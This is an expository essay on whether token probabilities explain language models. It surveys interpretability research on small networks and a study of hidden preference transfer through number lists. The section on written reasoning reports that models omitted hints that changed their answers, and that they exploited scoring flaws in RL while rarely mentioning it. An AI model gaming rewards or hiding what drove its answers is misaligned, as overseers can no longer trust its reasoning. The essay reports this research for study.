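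Entropy is also useful in training. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, updating the weights using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This worked about as well as ordinary training for the model with 8 billion weights, and better for larger ones. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse. Many of the high-entropy tokens were words that set the direction of an argument, such as "suppose" or "however". Wang and colleagues also call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, but they selected them by entropy, without checking whether each one changed the answer.

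Part of this result follows from the softmax formula. The derivative of log pᵢ with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − pᵢ, which is 0.03 for a token drawn with a probability of 0.97 and 0.6 for one with a probability of 0.4. Rewarding a nearly certain token therefore changes little. The formula does not explain why leaving such tokens out improved the larger models. A token's entropy also does not explain why the network spread its probability over several options there, or why one of them led to better mathematics.

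### A preference carried by numbers

In the cases above, somebody who read the training text could at least see why an output was probable. *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), describes a case in which reading the text doesn't help. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numbers in the required format. Then they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

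A statistical explanation that refers only to the data has trouble accounting for this. The lists do not mention owls, and the effect mostly vanished when the student started from a different base model, although the lists were the same. What a network learns from the numbers therefore depends on its weights.

One explanation is that the student shares the teacher's starting point. Suppose acquiring the preference shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on number lists respond to small changes in the weights. The outputs then shift by JΔ. If the student has the original weights and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which can't be negative. So learning to imitate the teacher on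 numbers moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst brings them no closer, and the student may acquire the preference as a result. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps, or which preferences will transfer.

*It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), proposes a more specific mechanism called token entanglement. In the matrix that produces the logits, each token has its own vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the final activations. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, but each vector has only a few thousand entries, so the vectors cannot all be linearly independent. Changing the activations to favour "owl" will also raise the logits of any tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction, and some of these may be numbers.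 A teacher that favours owls would then write those numbers slightly more often, and a student that learned to write them would also come to favour owls.

Zur and colleagues supported this by telling models that they loved a particular number, which made the entangled animal a more likely answer. This shows that such links exist, but not that they cause the transfer between teacher and student. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested that directly and found that the transfer did not need entanglement across the whole vocabulary. It depended mainly on a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Excluding these tokens from training removed most of the effect. Training a single early layer was enough to produce the transfer, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation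 based only on the final matrix.

Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues also counts against entanglement as a full explanation. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it a few extra outputs with no meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to imitate only the extra outputs on images of random noise, and the student could recognize more than half of real digits. Such a network has no vocabulary of words. The shared starting weights explain why transfer is possible in both experiments, and in the number lists it happens at the divergence tokens. Entanglement may still help in some models, but the evidence that it is necessary is weak.

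All three explanations refer to probabilities, since the student learns only from which numbers the teacher makes more likely. But each also depends on a fact about the network, such as its starting weights or the directions of its token vectors, so counting numbers in ordinary text could not have revealed the connection to owls.

### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

People often ask a model why it gave an answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the model can't tell them, because its explanation comes from another series of next-token predictions, made without access to the weights or activations that produced the first answer. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe. In a well-known incident, lawyers in New York asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented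 were real, and it replied that they were.

Sarkar's warning is sensible, but the argument is hasty. When a model writes an explanation directly after its answer, attention can still draw on vectors computed while producing the answer. The model therefore has some access to its earlier activations, and whether it uses them to report accurately is an empirical question. Conde and colleagues more cautiously say that models may not be able to introspect on their own mechanisms, and that a model may give a textbook account whatever happens inside it, as Claude does when it says that it adds numbers by carrying the one.

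Reasoning that a model writes before its answer becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer. The reasoning can therefore be a cause of the answer, but it can still omit other causes. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or an answer key apparently left in the file by mistake. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

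A second experiment used reinforcement learning in environments where a flaw in the scoring let a model earn rewards with wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the environments they mentioned it in less than 2%.

Both models are out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The experiment is also better at detecting omissions than at measuring how much of the reasoning is accurate. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have worked through the question as it describes, and used the hint only to settle a close choice between answers. Hints are also a special case, because a model can use one in a single step, whereas it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results. But the experiment shows that reasoning can read like a complete justification when it leaves out something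 that changed the answer.

Resampling can also show that a sentence in the reasoning affected the final answer, if changing the sentence changes the answer. In both tests, the researcher has to intervene and observe the result, because reading the reasoning is not enough.

### Two meanings of "probability"

The claim that token probabilities explain a language model can mean two things, depending on which probabilities are meant. The first kind is the probability of a text in human writing. We can estimate this without using the model, and it predicted which cipher messages GPT-4 would get wrong. The second kind is the probability that the network itself assigns to a token. This predicts the model's output as well as anything could, because the program draws tokens according to these probabilities, adjusted by the sampling settings. But it is a poor explanation of why the model wrote "Paris",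 because it only restates that the model was likely to write it.

We still need to know why the network assigned those probabilities. The frequency of similar text often explains much of this, especially for a small model or a familiar phrase, but it explains little about the shuffled cipher messages. McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature zero, so whenever it decoded one of these messages correctly, the network had given the right token the highest logit at every step, even though nobody had written that sentence before.

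## Complete explanations of small networks

Outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-4's internals to find the procedure it used on the shuffled messages. But they can train small networks on simple tasks and examine their internal computations. In a few cases, they have worked out nearly the whole procedure that a small network uses.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In modular addition, the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, much as the hours start over on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

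Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-block transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the network should give the highest logit to the correct sum. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 50 comes after 49. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

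The network learned to convert numbers into angles. They can be pictured on a dial, with each number 14/113 of a turn past the one before. The number 100 is then at 12.39 turns, which is the same position as 0.39 turns, or 140.2°, and 50 is at 70.1°. Adding the angles gives 210.3°, the position of 37. We don't need to subtract 113 from 150, because 113 steps make 14 full turns and end where they began.

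The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If a dial makes k turns in 113 steps, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding supplies the cosines and sines of wa and wb for the two inputs a and b. Attention and the feed-forward layer then combine them according to two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 100 and 50, the first gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the second gives −0.504. The last two matrices compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

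cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result for c = 37 is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. For c = 38 it is 0.71, but for c = 45 it is 0.998, because eight steps on this dial make almost one full turn. A single dial therefore barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. The network uses five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their results. If all five counted equally, the totals would be 5 for 37, 1.40 for 45, and −1.97 for 38.

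Nanda and colleagues fitted this formula to the network's logits using five coefficients, one for each dial. The network has more than 200,000 weights and produces about 1.4 million logits across all possible sums. The fitted formula explained 95% of the variance in those logits and had a lower loss on new sums than the network itself. The formula nearly passes Marr's test, because anyone who knows it can write a program that adds modulo 113 the same way without training a network.

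### How interventions confirmed the account

Regular patterns in the activations might have had no effect on the output, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the network's calculations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits increased the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, probably because most of what they removed was noise.

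They also intervened on the feed-forward layer. The account implies that only ten directions in its activations matter, a cosine and a sine for each dial. When they kept only these ten, the loss fell by half. When they removed only these ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the layer's 512 units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which increased the loss by 3% and had no effect on accuracy.

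Knowing the algorithm also helped Nanda and colleagues explain grokking, the network's sudden jump from memorizing examples to answering new sums correctly. They tracked the five frequencies and found that the algorithm had started to form after about 1,400 passes through the training data. The sudden improvement came after about 9,400 passes, while training was removing the memorized answers. Beckmann and Queloz add that when networks grok, they usually become simpler by measures such as description length. However, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the improvement would come.

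Their paper says that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a gap. The identities multiply cosines and sines together, while a feed-forward unit only adds up its weighted inputs and sets negative totals to zero. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the right products came out of this layer, but not how the units produced them. The later paper's answer is that the layer performs numerical integration, a way of estimating the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips. It appeared almost two years after the original account. (It also notes that some networks learn a different method for the same task, called the "pizza" algorithm.)

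### Measuring how complete an explanation is

Researchers can easily miss a gap like this if they rely on their own sense that they understand a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test: a good explanation should make it possible to prove, with little computation, that the network is accurate.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. Each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as 40 and about 480 times as much as 36.

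Let s̄ be a network's true accuracy over all inputs, and suppose a proof shows that s̄ ≥ b. Gross and colleagues measure the proof in two ways. Its tightness is b/s̄, which is 1 if the proof guarantees the network's full accuracy. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate b. An empty proof has no length and guarantees nothing. A brute-force proof consists of running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, which gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the network achieves it.

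An explanation shortens the proof by letting it handle many inputs at once. For example, because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that a network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. But the proof must assume that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover causes as much error as it could.

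| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is a further 25 points weaker. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

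Although the explanation is convincing, it can guarantee only 70%. This is because the weights only approximately follow the rule of favouring larger numbers, and the proof has to allow for the worst combination of the remaining errors. If a calculation contains 100 independent errors of +1 or −1, their total will typically be around 10, but it could be 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices in the attention calculation separately, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. This would be a bigger problem in a network with many layers.

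*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because researchers can use them to measure the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism, however it was found. But a weak guarantee from a proof doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, since worst-case reasoning may be too pessimistic. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate typical behavior instead.

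### Networks small enough to write on a page

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, uses estimates of this kind. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each, trained on four families of simple tasks. In the family ARC has studied longest, recurrent networks output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of activations after each.

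The network with 10 weights takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. After analysing it, ARC built a version by hand that is always correct. This version has two units, and any negative result in a unit is set to zero. After the first number, x₀, the units compute x₀ and −x₀. After the second, x₁, they compute x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units hold 3 and 0, and then 2 and 0. The first unit ends up positive, which means the second number is larger, so the answer is the first position.

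The trained network works in much the same way, except that two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2¹¹. It therefore makes mistakes when the two numbers are very close. From the weights alone, ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate.

ARC counts this calculation as an explanation because it derives the network's accuracy from its structure, without using test results. One standard for such an estimate is the matching sampling principle, under which it should be at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation.

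A stricter method, surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained, measured in bits. If a weight could equally have been positive or negative, finding that it is positive adds one bit. For the 10-weight network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing coefficients adds 4, and two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into choosing its weights, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

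A network with 32 weights finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though with less confidence. The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC has not managed to fully explain this one.

ARC worked out roughly what five of the network's 16 units do. One holds the largest number read so far, excluding the latest, or zero if none of those is positive. Others involve the largest number when one position is left out. Leaving out the largest number gives the answer, the second-largest, just as leaving the 9 out of 3, 9 and 7 makes 7 the largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have many more connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's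 units with those of the handmade one. It also did not account for the errors in its approximations, so it could not derive the 95.3% from the weights.

Running the 432-weight network on ten numbers takes fewer than 6,000 multiplications and additions, so a person doing one per second could follow the whole calculation in under two hours. ARC still has no algorithmic explanation of the network, because such an explanation requires more than following every step.

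Guest and colleagues could reply that the network is understood and that ARC's standard is peculiar. The standard is strict, since someone might understand a network's strategy well without being able to calculate its error rate. ARC describes its own approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not" as interpretability. Even by a looser standard, though, we would want to know what the other 11 units do.

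ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as testing does. In a talk at the end of August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's Jacob Hilton still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a related problem, presenting a method that is more efficient than testing for very wide networks with random weights. However, those networks are untrained, so they contain no learned algorithm to explain.

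### Training a network to be easier to explain

AlgZoo's networks are hard to explain partly because so many of their units affect one another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit has only a few connections.

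The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task while everything else was fixed at its average activation. The circuits it found were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code.

One task is to close quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, whether single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes (units and other individual numbers inside the model) and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the final position, which raises the logit of the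 matching mark. When Gao and colleagues froze only the nodes in circuits like this one, performance on the tasks dropped sharply.

Another task is to decide whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or, if it is inside another list, two. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the earlier tokens, rather than counting the brackets, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02.

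Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list with too many brackets by putting unmatched ones in a comment beforehand. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results support the explanation better than a neat diagram would, because it predicted mistakes that nobody had been looking for.

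The circuits may not show everything that matters. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing the rest of the model at its average is an imperfect test. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

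For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits simpler and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep the circuits clear beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model.

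Researchers have tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers.

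### From small networks to large ones

Saying that a language model can be explained "in principle" may mean that nothing about trained networks rules out a complete algorithmic explanation. Results from the smallest networks support this. The modular-addition network learned to use angles during training, without being designed to, yet researchers found a short description that accounts for nearly all of its behaviour. Being trained therefore does not in itself make a network impossible to explain.

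A few successes cannot establish that every trained network has an explanation people could find and understand. ARC's difficulty explaining a network with 432 weights does not refute this stronger claim either, because someone may still explain that network.

The successes are also poor evidence about large models because researchers chose tasks they expected to be manageable. Modular addition follows a single rule, and mathematicians already knew the identities that the network uses. Much of what a language model must encode, like Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons, does not follow from any rule. A complete explanation would have to cover those facts and a huge number of procedures that may share the same units. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits, and larger ones.

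Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they examined closely, which they had picked because they looked simple. Automation could reduce this time, and they hope that sparse circuits will make automation easier. But automation would not help if no short explanation existed, and they admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

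## Whether the same probabilities can come from different computations

Researchers explained these small networks by examining their weights and activations. Working out a network's method from its next-token distributions alone would be easier, but it is possible only if different methods produce different distributions.

Two systems could answer one-digit sums such as "7 + 8 =" in different ways. One looks up the answer in a table of 100 entries, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The other counts up from the first number. For 7 + 8, it counts eight steps up from 7, carries a one when it passes 9, and gets 15. If both systems give the right answer a probability of 0.97 and divide the remaining 0.03 equally among the wrong ones, their distributions agree on all 100 prompts, so we can't tell from those distributions which system uses the table.

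The two systems give different probabilities for the prompt "27 + 58 =". The counting system gets 5 in the units column, carries one, gets 8 in the tens column, and gives 85 a probability of 0.97. The table has no entry for this sum, so the system that uses it might spread its probability evenly over the 199 answers from 0 to 198, which gives 85 about 0.005. But if someone enlarged the table to 10,000 entries, the two systems would agree again until a prompt included a three-digit number. A large enough table can match the rule on any finite list of prompts.

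### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block describes a table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine that looks up its side of a conversation. Block notes that English has a finite number of words and that people can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. He imagines programmers recording every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recordings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the recordings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

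Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only echoes its programmers. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He does not require an intelligent system to process information as we do. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but reasoned by other methods.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whether or not we call the machine intelligent, it and Aunt Bertha could give the same replies by different methods. Similarly, a table that stored a language model's next-token distribution for every text up to the model's length limit would give exactly the same probabilities without using attention or feed-forward layers.

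One objection is that such a table would be too large to exist. Block discusses an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense (a figure he calls arbitrary) and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. If the table held only one reply to each remark, only the judge's 50 sentences would vary, but that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

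That answer works for Block's purpose, but it is less useful for explaining a real network. If the table can't exist, no language model is one, so we can learn something about how a model works from its behaviour and size. But this rules out only the complete table. It does not show which of many compact methods the model uses, and Block suggests that a smaller store of conversations plus some tricks might do as well as most people, who misread questions and get bored. The argument from size also relies on more than outputs. Similarly, Block argues that anyone who defines intelligence as giving sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially has already agreed that internal processing matters.

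Block's other example avoids the problem of a growing table. He imagines a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It could simulate you for a decade with the same equations it uses for an hour. It would give the same answers to philosophical questions as you, but it would compute them using particle physics.

### Clocks and pizzas

Trained networks can also solve the same problem by different compact methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some networks added angles, as Nanda and colleagues' network did, and others used a different method. Zhong and colleagues call the first method the clock algorithm and the second the pizza algorithm.

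Both methods place the numbers around a circle, as on a 12-hour clock. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, while the pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between them. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 2. If they are both 8, it is at 8, directly opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and every pair that does so has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

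The methods give different logits to a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between adjacent numbers, which is 30° on the 12-hour clock. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre on a circle of radius 1.

| Inputs that add up to 4 | Clock logit for 4 | Pizza logit for 4 |
|---|---|---|
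| 8 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 11 | 1 | 0 |

The last pair is a problem for the pizza algorithm, because 5 and 11 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The trained network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so inputs far apart on one circle may be close together on another. The network's accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one.

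Which method a network learns depends partly on its design. The clock algorithm has to multiply the inputs' coordinates, which attention can help with. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with units that set negative numbers to zero. One unit outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a network whose attention was fixed to treat all positions equally. When they trained networks in which attention played a larger role, the learned method switched sharply from pizza to clock. Many other networks used neither method. Among one-layer transformers that got every held-out sum right, only 34% had clearly circular embeddings.

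The clock and pizza networks always give the same answers at temperature zero, but they assign different probabilities. After isolating a circle in the pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Someone with access to the logits could therefore find evidence of the method without examining the activations. But this evidence can't be conclusive, because a table with 3,481 entries (59 × 59) could store the pizza network's logits for every pair of inputs and give exactly the same probabilities without using circles or midpoints.

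### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer match, comparing two networks that draw a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, which nobody could display for a language model.

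The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones would be parents of the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers without changing its calculations. They then gave a second network the same layers, started it with random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the first network's picture of a skull, and the two pictures look identical.

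The researchers compared the networks by drawing each unit's activation at every pixel as a separate picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units show a disorderly patchwork, and the left and right sides do not match until the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas changing any one weight in the trained network only distorts the picture.

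Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They also tested whether the trained network is just as orderly when we look at combinations of units instead of single ones. They still found disorder in the combinations they tried, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

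In this case, comparing outputs on every input would not reveal the difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. The difference could still matter because further training changes the weights, and the Picbreeder network seems much better suited to learning a second face.

The evidence that language models are fractured is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that in all three trials of each question, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. They conclude that it used different algorithms for the two questions, but it might have used a single unreliable method that fails with some words. They also point out that such failures may disappear in larger models even if the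 fracture remains, in which case researchers would have to look inside the model to find it.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Even a model's weights and activations may fit several explanations of its computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network trained to output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

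They began by looking for circuits and then interpreting them:

1. List every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.
2. Delete everything else, run the remaining circuit on test inputs, and keep it if it makes no mistakes.
3. Go through the circuit layer by layer and list every logic gate (such as AND or OR) that each unit could be computing, given its activations and the interpretation of the units before it.

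This produced 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. The number is large partly because the same unit can fit more than one gate. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only those above 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. One possible algorithm for this task checks for at least one 1 but not two, like the three units described earlier. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, and answers "yes" if either is true. To test an algorithm, they assigned each of its intermediate results to a group of units, with some activations standing for 0 and others for 1. They then ran the network on one input,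 replaced a group's activations with those from another input, and made the corresponding change in the algorithm. An assignment was perfect if the network and the algorithm gave the same output after every such replacement. They tested two algorithms and found perfect assignments for both, 159 in total.

As the number of units per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation.

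These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different units, and some circuits may differ only by a unit that contributes little. The task also has only four basic inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to match. When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though not significantly beyond four gates. A language model must use its units for far more tasks, which may allow fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

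### Mappings that do too much

Researchers can find almost any algorithm in almost any network if they allow a complicated enough mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect and tests the idea on language models.

One of their tasks uses sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second one named. The algorithm then answers with the other name. The test works as follows:

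1. Run the model on a sentence and take the activations from one layer.
2. Use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to turn them into an equally long list of new numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variable.
3. Replace those numbers with the ones from another sentence, in which the other person may be the giver.
4. Convert the list back into activations, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm says it should.

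Sutter and colleagues train the alignment map to make step 4 succeed as often as possible, then measure how often the step succeeds on examples they held back from training.

Sutter and colleagues compared maps of different complexity. The simplest leaves the activations as they are, so the variable has to occupy particular units. A linear map can rotate the activations, so the variable can occupy any set of directions. The most flexible maps are themselves neural networks. With these, they achieved almost perfect success on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, including models whose weights were still random. An untrained model cannot do the task, so it is hard to believe that it contains an algorithm for it.

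The theorem explains how a map could succeed for the wrong reason, by doing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, much as Block's programmers do the thinking for his machine. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, that every layer can lead to any output, and that the network solves the task. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the variable's value, and set activations that make the later layers give the required answer.

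The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments on a smaller network, even the flexible map did no better than about 50% for one algorithm, which they attribute to the map being too small.

### How to choose between explanations

The most direct solution is to restrict the map, and many researchers already allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' name task, a linear map came close to perfect only for the fully trained model with 410 million weights. A linear map can therefore distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. But it could miss information that some networks seem to store in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

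One reasonable rule is to count the map as part of the explanation. If an explanation has to be shorter than the weights, a map that is itself a large neural network helps little, and it would need explaining too. Nanda and colleagues' short formula for modular addition meets this standard much better. But the rule won't help much with the two-input task, where many of the competing explanations are short. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

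Interventions alone are not enough to test an explanation, because the explanations in both studies had already passed them, and Sutter and colleagues' maps also passed on held-out examples. Researchers can also check a prediction that played no part in finding the explanation. For example, a model that uses the pizza algorithm should have trouble when two inputs are nearly opposite each other, and Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes on long lists. The algorithm that Sutter and colleagues "found" in untrained models fails even a basic check, because it implies that these models will write the correct name when nobody intervenes, which they do not. This does not refute the theorem, because the theorem applies to networks that do solve the task.

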